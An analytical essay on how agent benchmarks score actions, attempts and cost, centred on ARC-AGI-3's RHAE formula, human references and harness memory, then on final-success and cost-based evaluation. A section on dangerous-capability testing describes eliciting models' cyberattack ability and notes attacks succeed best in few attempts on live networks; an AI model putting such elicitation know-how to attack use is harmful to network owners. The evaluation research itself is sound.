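ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a turn on which the agent submits a command, move or input that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, calls to software tools and retries inside the model do not change the game, so they do not count. An agent could build its own copy of a game from what it has seen and test a hundred plans on the copy, and only the moves it finally made in the real game would count. Bakhtin and colleagues discouraged private use of PHYRE's simulator, which already existed, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out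 the rules before it can simulate anything.

Under this definition, an undo counts as an action because it changes the state, so a mistake that the agent takes back uses two actions. Undo can still reduce the total. In the earlier example of a game whose difficult decision comes at move 40, an agent that could not undo moves needed about 400 moves to test ten options. With undo, it needs 39 moves to reach the decision and then at most 20 more, two for each option.

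It is less clear how resets are counted. ARC Prize's documentation lists a reset command, which restarts the current level, or the whole game if the agent has not acted since the level began. A reset changes the state, so by the definition it should count as an action. It is harder to tell whether the moves before it still count. The technical report describes the count as all actions on first exposure to the game, which suggests that they do. Yet it also mentions human testers who had reached a solution and then reset the level to improve their efficiency, which would lower their count only if the reset erased the earlier moves. The testers may have misjudged what the researchers were counting. But if human counts did start afresh, the human reference would leave out some exploration that might be counted for an agent.

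A move without effect, such as walking into a wall, should be free if one takes the definition literally, because it leaves the state alone. ARC Prize does not say so outright, and the difference is not trivial. Suppose the human reference is 20 actions and the agent makes 40 moves, ten of them into walls. It scores 25% on the level if the bumps count and 44% if they do not. (Once a game is over, the server rejects every command except a reset and returns an error, according to ARC Prize, so those commands never reach the game at all.)

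### How RHAE turns actions into a score

Let $h_l$ be the number of actions the human reference needs for level $l$, and $a_l$ the number the agent needs. If the agent completes the level, it scores

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and if it does not, it scores zero. (The equation in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32. ARC Prize's own explanation of the equation and its current rules both set the maximum at 1.15.)

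The levels then go into a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$,

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

RHAE is the plain average of $E$ over all games.

ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In one public game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so level 6 would dominate a total for the whole game. The weights favour later levels because an agent can sometimes pass the early ones by chance. The 1.15 cap limits the credit for a lucky shortcut. Without it, an agent that finds a two-action exploit in a 20-action level would score 100 times the human level. The other cap, the first term in the formula for $E$, prevents an agent from using bonuses on fast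 levels to make up for levels it never finished.

For example, in a game with five levels, an agent might take as many actions as the human on levels 1 and 3, take twice as many on levels 2 and 4, and fail level 5.

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
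| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | | 5.5 |

The game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%, although the agent completed 80% of the levels. The plain average of its ratios is 60%. Squaring the ratios lowers the average to 50%, and applying the weights lowers it further to 36.7%.

If the agent played level 4 as efficiently as the human, its score would rise to 56.7%. If it instead finished level 5 for the first time, its score would rise to only 45% using twice the human's actions, or 38% using five times the human's actions. Anyone who mainly wants the games solved would value finishing level 5 more.

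In official runs, ARC Prize cuts an agent off once it has used five times the median human's actions on a level, because a full test of a strong model costs tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow solution would earn at most 4% for the level, but this accounts only for the level itself. The levels come in order, so an agent that is cut off on level 2 never reaches levels 3 to 5. If the agent in the table had needed six times the human's actions on level 2, it would have scored 33.7% without the cut-off and 6.7% with it.

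### Which human

At launch, the reference for each level was the second-best first-time player. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median player among those who completed the level. If the number of players is even, the reference is the slower of the two middle players, so it is third place out of either four or five. The median is calculated separately for each level, so the reference for a whole game may combine the results of several people.

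ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the reference changed. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing its consequences, and the wrong choice made the lowest action count impossible to reach, however well they played afterwards. A reference near the top of the field rewarded luck on such levels. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the reference on every level but one still scored below 100% overall, because nothing could offset the weak level. ARC Prize put the net effect of both changes at about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

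Under the higher cap, a score of 100% no longer guarantees that an agent matched or beat the human on every level. In a game with five levels, an agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first four needs only 0.70 on the last to reach 100%, so it can take almost 20% more actions there than the human. ARC Prize's announcement nevertheless describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the median human on every level.

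The second-best of about ten players was arguably a harsh standard for "human level". The median is milder, but it still leaves out players who gave up on the level. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games show 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. If only two or three people complete a level, the second-best player is also the median player, so the April change made no difference there. This happened in five of the public games on the last level, which carries the most weight.

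Even people who finish every level would not average 100%. If three players solve a level in 10, 20 and 40 actions, the reference is 20 and their scores are 115%, 100% and 25%, which average 80%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's play logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

At launch, ARC Prize reported that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The Decoder pointed out that these figures are on different scales. The human figure means that at least two people out of about ten finished each game, which is closer to a pass@10 than to an RHAE score. A fairer comparison would be roughly 48% against less than 1%, which is still a very large gap.

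The reference may be too easy in another respect. Testers were paid $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer actions, and they had about 90 minutes to play as many games as they could. They would probably have used fewer actions if they had been trying to. This does not obviously favour the models, though, since according to OpenAI they aren't told how they will be scored either.

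### What squaring does to the ranking

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions because it thinks a plain ratio blurs the difference between nearly human play and clearly worse play. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human would score 50% under the plain ratio but scores 25% under the squared one. For ten times as many actions, squaring lowers the score from 10% to 1%.

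This can change which agent comes out ahead over several levels, but not on a single level. Suppose one agent completes all five levels of a game, taking twice as many actions as the human on each, and another matches the human on the first three levels and then fails.

| Score | Completes everything at twice the human's actions | Matches the human on levels 1 to 3, then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | 100% | 60% |
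| Weighted average of plain ratios | 50% | 40% |
| RHAE | 25% | 40% |

Penalising brute force doesn't seem a good enough reason for this reversal. An agent that tries everything may need ten or a hundred times as many actions as a person, and a plain ratio already reduces its score to 10% or 1%. Squaring takes the most points from agents that finish levels at a half or a third of human efficiency. These agents have worked out the game but play it somewhat clumsily.

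Squaring also makes the choice of reference matter more. Suppose the second-best player needs 20 actions on a level, the median player 30 and the agent 60. Changing the reference from the second-best player to the median player raises the plain ratio by half, from 33% to 50%, but more than doubles the squared score, from 11% to 25%.

### Two memory settings

A count of actions measures learning only if the agent can remember what it learned from them. That depends partly on the harness, the software that supplies the model's observations, memory and tools.

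ARC Prize began with a bare harness because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of the people who had built software around it. It had seen that results from a specialised harness could be misleading. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

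OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the bare harness also distorted scores. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had just scored 7.8% in the official test, which seemed odd for a system that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the model's games and found two causes. First, after every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning behind it. Sol could still see a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Second, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part, so Sol also lost its early moves and what they had revealed.

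The researchers switched on two general settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text, mostly because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move.

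OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and it used the easier public games. Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, show roughly how much easier they are. But the comparison used the same model on the same games, so neither fact explains why the score tripled. Under the original harness, Sol had been losing much of what it learned from its actions.

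Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if the developer did not create them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that models with different settings may not be strictly comparable, but found this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

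Smaller changes can also raise scores. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) kept the model fixed and added one instruction encouraging the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. Average RHAE rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across the four configurations tested. Rodionov then had a script, rather than the agent, press reset whenever a game was over, although the agent already knew the convention. This change alone closed roughly 34 to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent built specially for ARC-AGI-3. The better scores came with higher costs, so some of the gain may be due to extra computation.

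ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface and, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features supplied by the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between turns and compact long histories, so its results show what the model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

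### From below 1% to 100%

The technical report lists launch scores on the semi-private set of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20. The Decoder's figures at launch put Gemini first, at 0.37%, and Opus third. The scores are too close to rank the models reliably. In a game with six levels, matching the human on the tutorial and then failing earns 1/21 of the game's score, which adds about 0.09 points to the average over 55 games. Doing this in about six such games would be enough to reach the top score of 0.5%.

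Scores stayed at this level through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the two models 0.43% and 0.18%. Then they rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows:

| Date (2026) | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
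| 9 November | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The October entry on ARC Prize's own pages confirms Google's result. The list does not show which harness produced each score, and it evidently mixes them. The 7.78% comes from the bare harness that OpenAI objected to, while GPT-6 reached its 99.95% with the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100% for GPT-6.2 also depended on an adapter.

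ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. The dollar figures are the cost of a whole run on the semi-private set, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
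|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort scores 96.7%, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. The article also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models had different harnesses. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement for two months.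 A better model accounts for the first 55 points and better memory for the remaining 37, so the headline's "harness, not the model" goes too far.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes this as effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark, and ARC Prize agreed that Astra had matched and surpassed people by its measure of action efficiency. The reference represents typical members of the public who completed the level, so an average tester would have done worse than the reference.

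According to ARC Prize, frontier models show a roughly on-off pattern. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally finishes in about as many actions as a person would. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, because even an AI that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. It says this is still true of brute-force methods. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition were brute-force searches, and they scored 12.58% and 6.71% on three hidden games.

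ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It also takes Astra's results as support for counting actions, because completed levels alone would not have shown how little experience the model needed.

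The raw action counts show this, but RHAE barely does. An agent reaches the maximum score for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human, so Astra, which used half as many, would have scored the same with only 10% fewer. If the on-off pattern holds, and models either fail a level or play it at roughly human efficiency, most level scores will be close to zero or one, and RHAE will be little more than a weighted completion rate.

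## The case for scoring only final success

Some researchers have reasons to disregard counts of attempts or actions, even where those counts distinguish between agents. Engineers who train robots in simulation want a robot that works, and evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities want to know the most a model can do, so neither group has much use for a score that rewards succeeding in fewer tries. But hardly anyone defends scoring only final success for every purpose, and many who lean towards it also measure something else, such as training time.

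### Cheap simulated experience

Counting attempts makes practical sense when each one takes a lot of time or money, but in a fast simulator each takes almost none. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a simulator that runs thousands of copies of it at once on one graphics processor (GPU). All the copies follow the same policy, which learns from their combined data. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty minutes for uneven ground, and the policy then worked on the real robot. Earlier projects on difficult terrain had needed between 12 and 120 hours of training.

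ANYmal still needed a great deal of experience. Training updated the policy 1,500 times. With 98,304 simulated steps per update, one of the batch sizes that Rudin and colleagues tested, that makes about 147 million steps, or 34 days of continuous walking. Collecting that much experience would be a serious obstacle for one real robot, but it hardly matters when a simulator can do it in minutes.

Driving gives a more extreme example. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple simulator in which a single learning policy controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. The researchers put the cost below $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the whole run. The resulting policy beat the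 best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. A benchmark that penalised every kilometre of training would rate this method very poorly, even though the run was inexpensive.

When interaction is this easy to collect, "the primary focus naturally shifts from sample efficiency to wall-clock training time", according to *FlashRFCL* (2026), a study of robot learning from demonstrations. Wall-clock time, or how long the training takes, matters because engineers rarely train a robot only once. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) explains that they train a policy in simulation, try it on the real machine, find something the simulator got wrong, correct it and train again.

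Ranking methods by training time instead of number of interactions can change the order. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared three learning methods on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO learns from experience gathered with its current policy, then discards it. SAC stores and reuses old experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions than PPO, but PPO ran in 2,048 copies of the environment at once and often reached a good policy first.

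In this comparison, SAC and TD-MPC2 each ran on only one copy of the environment, because that is how people usually run them. Seo and colleagues ran improved versions of SAC and of TD3, another method that reuses experience, on thousands of copies. Both taught simulated humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes on one GPU, well ahead of PPO. Part of the reason is that simulating rough ground is slow, so it helps to learn more from each simulated step. When the simulator is the bottleneck, even someone who cares only about training time has a reason to want sample efficiency.

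Training time is also harder to compare between laboratories than the number of queries. *FlashSAC* (2026), another study of robot control, used identical hardware for all its timings and measured simulation and learning separately. Even when simulation is fast, learning still adds to training time. Fast simulation is a good reason to stop counting queries, but it justifies ignoring training altogether only if the training time is negligible too.

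### Mistakes that nobody can reset

All of this depends on an accurate enough simulator. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that learning to drive by reinforcement learning takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. The same study tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software, but its policies did not match them. Gigaflow's safety record of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents also comes from simulation.

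One answer is to let agents make their dangerous mistakes in simulation. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) trained agents that had to earn reward while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. With about 8,000 parallel environments, the agents earned about as much reward as in the standard setting, kept to the limit better, and needed much less training time.

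But some mistakes appear only on the real robot, which is why Seo and colleagues describe a cycle of repeated testing and retraining. An engineer who willingly runs a billion simulated steps might still want to know how many times the real robot will fall. It makes sense to count real attempts separately, even if the number of simulated ones doesn't matter.

### Training once and using the result many times

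A second argument is that training is a one-off expense, while the benefits of a better agent recur with every use. Suppose learner A uses 1,000 simulator queries and then succeeds 90% of the time, while learner B uses 100,000 queries and succeeds 95% of the time. If each query costs $0.01, A costs $10 to train and B costs $1,000. If each later failure costs $5, failures cost an average of $0.50 per use for A and $0.25 for B. B costs $990 more to train but saves $0.25 per use, so it makes up the difference after 3,960 uses.

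| Number of uses | Total cost of A | Total cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.50 | $1,000.25 |
| 1,000 | $510 | $1,250 |
| 3,960 | $1,990 | $1,990 |
| 100,000 | $50,010 | $26,000 |

In general, if the learners use $q_A$ and $q_B$ queries and reach success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, and if a query costs $c$ and a failure costs $L$, the break-even number of uses is

$$N^* = \frac{c\,(q_B - q_A)}{L\,(p_B - p_A)}$$

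A is a hundred times more sample-efficient than B, but B's final success rate is five percentage points higher. Which learner is the better buy depends on the number of uses, which neither score includes, and just as much on prices. B pays off after 40 uses if a query costs a hundredth of a cent, but only after 396,000 if each query is a $1 trial on a real robot.

Some developers have made this calculation for their own systems, although their savings come from cheaper or faster operation instead of fewer failures. *ML-Agent* (2025) trained a language model to do machine-learning engineering for $322.81, and estimates that the savings over agents that rely on prompting alone typically cover this cost after a few thousand runs. *SUN* (2026) trained a robot controller to produce demonstrations about ten times as fast as a person operating the robot by hand. The time saved matched the training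 time after 225 to 854 successful demonstrations, depending on the task.

*TRACER* (2026) trained a system that decides which tool results an agent should keep in its working memory. Training cost $2,800, and the system saves about $0.117 per session, so it takes nearly 24,000 sessions to break even. A service with 1,000 sessions a day would reach that point in 24 days, but one with ten a day would need more than six years. The estimate leaves out maintenance and any change in how often the agent succeeds.

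Maintenance can determine which learner costs less, because tasks change. If website redesigns forced both learners in the example to retrain after every 2,000 uses, each cycle would cost $1,010 for A and $1,500 for B, so B would never catch up. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) compares maintaining an agent's software with maintaining it and also training the model. It says that the better choice depends on, among other things, how much work recurs and how often the same failures come back, and that no experiment has yet estimated the break-even point.

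If a task comes up only once, the attempts spent learning it can't be spread over later uses. In the first row of the table, B's total is almost a hundred times A's. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are like this, since an agent has no reason to play one again after winning. A developer can still spread general training over thousands of unrelated tasks, but the attempts an agent spends learning one game help with little else. Amortization is therefore a good reason not to count earlier general practice, but not a good reason to ignore attempts at a task that will never recur.

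### Slow starters and arbitrary budgets

The choice of budget can decide which training method looks best, just as it can decide which agent scores higher on a test. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways of training language models, mainly on mathematics problems. (A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.) They found that methods that look better on a small budget can be worse on a large one. To separate early speed from final performance, they fitted this curve to each training run:

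$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the success rate after computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to get halfway there, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, let two methods start from zero with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of that after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half of that. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads 25% to 15%. They tie at 9,000, and by 90,000 the second leads 58% to 49%. Any evaluator with a budget below 9,000 GPU-hours would pick the method with the lower ceiling.

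Khatri and colleagues found that training methods can differ in their performance ceiling or in how much computation they need to reach it. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Better scheduling left the ceiling about the same but reduced the computation needed to reach it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a crossover, in which a model with 32 billion parameters led at first and one with 72 billion later overtook it. With equal computation, the smaller model gets through more training steps.

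However, final success also depends on a budget, because someone has to decide when training ends, and that choice is arbitrary. A full curve avoids this problem better than a single late point, and it can also show where a method is heading. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Methods that learn slowly also don't always finish ahead. In some of Hamed and colleagues' comparisons, PPO needed far more interactions than TD-MPC2 and still ended below it.

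### The most a model can do

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has a different reason to allow many attempts. If the test stops too early, the evaluator may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests for such capabilities, calls for evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to use test methods that minimise the risk of understating what a model can do, for instance by adjusting how much computation the model may use.

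McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much difference this makes. They let six models submit up to 999 answers per run at a task, on five benchmarks. In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was right (or, on a medical benchmark, a partial score). In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Resubmission raised success on all five benchmarks, by between 6 percentage points on the mathematics test FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

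Even the 9.3 points depended on a checker. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, whether or not the model could identify it. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on the medical benchmark, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A generous budget may not reveal a ceiling either. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept rising with computation, with no plateau. The estimated pace of progress also depends on the budget. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the length of cyber task that models can handle doubled every 67 to 91 days when AISI gave them 2.5 million tokens per task, and every 40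 to 50 days with 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success over a range of budgets. So anyone looking for a ceiling still needs to measure success across budgets, including much larger ones than most benchmarks allow.

### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, shows how much a limit on attempts can matter. It has six problems, each worth up to 100 points and divided into subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the grader keeps their best score on each subtask.

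OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how its model o1-ioi took part in the 2024 contest under these rules. The model wrote thousands of candidate programs, and software chose which ones to submit. The software ran the candidates on test inputs the model had also written, grouped the programs that produced the same outputs, and ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. With this method, o1-ioi scored 213 points, roughly the middle of the field. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection software, o1-ioi scored 362.14, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

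| Model | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Selection software | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The 50 of 1,024 that used most computation | 395.64 |

Evidently o1-ioi could write programs worth a gold medal, but its software could not reliably pick them out. When it was allowed 10,000 submissions, the official grader picked them out instead. The resulting score of 362 is the better measure of what o1-ioi was capable of, while 213 is more useful for deciding whether to enter it in a contest.

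OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems. With 50 submissions per problem and a much simpler way of choosing them, it scored higher than o1-ioi had with 10,000. Among other things, o3 had learned to write a slow but dependable program and check its faster program's output against it. By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported a gold-medal score of 439.28 on the 2025 problems under the official rules.

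### When the checker makes mistakes

The olympiad's grader is about as reliable as a checker can be. Without a reliable checker, extra attempts may help little, because the right answer can be hard to find among the wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. For many problems the correct answer appeared only rarely, so choosing the most common answer would miss it.

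An unreliable checker limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose a model keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. If $p$ is the chance that any one answer is right, $T$ the share of right answers that the checker accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then the chance that the accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works through a case with $p = 0.4$, $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.47$. More attempts can raise accuracy from 40%, for a single unchecked answer, to at most 56%. Checking each answer many times and taking a majority vote lowers that limit to 50% in this example, because 60% of wrong answers pass a single check three times out of four and so nearly always win the vote. With a perfect checker, $F$ is zero and the limit is 100%.

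Extra attempts can even do harm over a whole benchmark. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) simulated what happens when programs that pass their tests but contain hidden bugs are penalized. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks. On the hard tasks that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong, so at some point the expected penalty from another attempt outweighs the expected gain.

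The number of attempts an evaluation of dangerous capabilities should allow depends on the threat. Someone using their own computer to develop an attack can see whether it works and can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing. On a live network, a few failures may alert the defenders and end the attack, so success within the first few attempts matters more.

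## The case for charging money, tokens and simulation time

An agent can think for hours between two attempts, and one simulator query can need thousands of times as much computation as another. A count of attempts or queries captures neither, so some researchers want benchmarks to count everything an agent uses. In their survey *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate an agent's total resource use from the tokens it generates (the words and word fragments that a language model writes) and what it uses for tools, memory and retries, whereas a count of attempts covers only the retries.

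### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made this case with an experiment on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. They took three elaborate agents with high reported scores. When a program fails the example tests that come with a problem, LDB debugs it, Reflexion writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again, and LATS explores a tree of alternative programs. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three much simpler methods:

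- *Retry* calls the same model up to five times, until a program passes the example tests.
- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones if the program fails.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than the GPT-3.5 version of LDB and cost less than half as much.

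The researchers who proposed the elaborate agents had not tested them against these baselines, so debugging and reflection were credited with gains that may have come simply from calling the model more often. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think evaluations should control for cost even if nobody cares about the money. They acknowledge that reflection and debugging may still help on programming tasks harder than HumanEval's.

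A limit on attempts would have revealed some of this by giving the simple methods as many attempts as the elaborate ones. But it would not have measured what an agent spends on reasoning and searching between attempts.

### The frontier of accuracy and cost

Kapoor and colleagues plot agents' accuracy against cost instead of ranking them by a single number. An agent is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks at $1 per task, B solves 90% at $5, and C solves 70% at $3. Neither A nor B beats C on both cost and accuracy. But tossing a coin before each task to choose between A and B would solve 75% of tasks at an average of $3 per task. Kapoor and colleagues allow such mixtures, so C is not on their frontier.

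The frontier excludes agents that are poor value, but choosing among the rest depends on how much a solved task is worth. B costs $4 more per task than A and its success rate is 30 percentage points higher, so it is worth the extra money only if a solved task is worth more than about $13.

Plotting cost also gives developers something to improve. On HotPotQA, Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts that worked as well as the standard ones, and cut the cost of each run by 53% with one model and 41% with another. (The search has its own cost, which takes about 1,350 tasks to recover.)

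*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. On a web-browsing test, two combinations of model and software differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

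More thinking often bought nothing. In 21 of 36 comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort left its accuracy the same or made it worse.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and money may buy more now. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, found a strong correlation (0.80) between score and cost across 23 agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.447 out of 1, at its maximum reasoning effort. At a lower effort setting, it achieved 61% of that score at 10% of the cost.

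Whether the lower setting is more efficient depends on what the user needs. Yang and colleagues call an agent efficient only if its work is good enough, and they recommend comparing agents' performance at equal cost or their cost at similar performance. The two settings of Opus 5.5 differ in both cost and performance, so they are different points on the frontier.

### Simulators with a price list

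*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on physics simulations, where the simulator, rather than the language model, can account for most of the cost. A physics simulator typically divides space into cells and time into steps. Smaller cells and steps give a more accurate result but take more computation. In each task, the agent adjusts one such setting and tries to get an accurate enough result with as little computation as possible.

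The benchmark has 11 simulators of fluids, solids and plasmas, each with a formula that counts its main operations, so a query counts as the same amount of computation on any computer. Cao and colleagues could not count operations this way for a twelfth simulator, so they measured its running time on one fixed machine and kept the results separate.

The simplest formula is for heat moving along a line:

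$$C = n_{\text{space}} \times n_t$$

Here $n_{\text{space}}$ is the number of cells and $n_t$ is the number of time steps. In this simulator, the time step has to shrink with the square of the cell width. Doubling the number of cells therefore quadruples the number of time steps, so the query requires eight times as much computation. Going from 100 cells to 800 multiplies the computation by 512.

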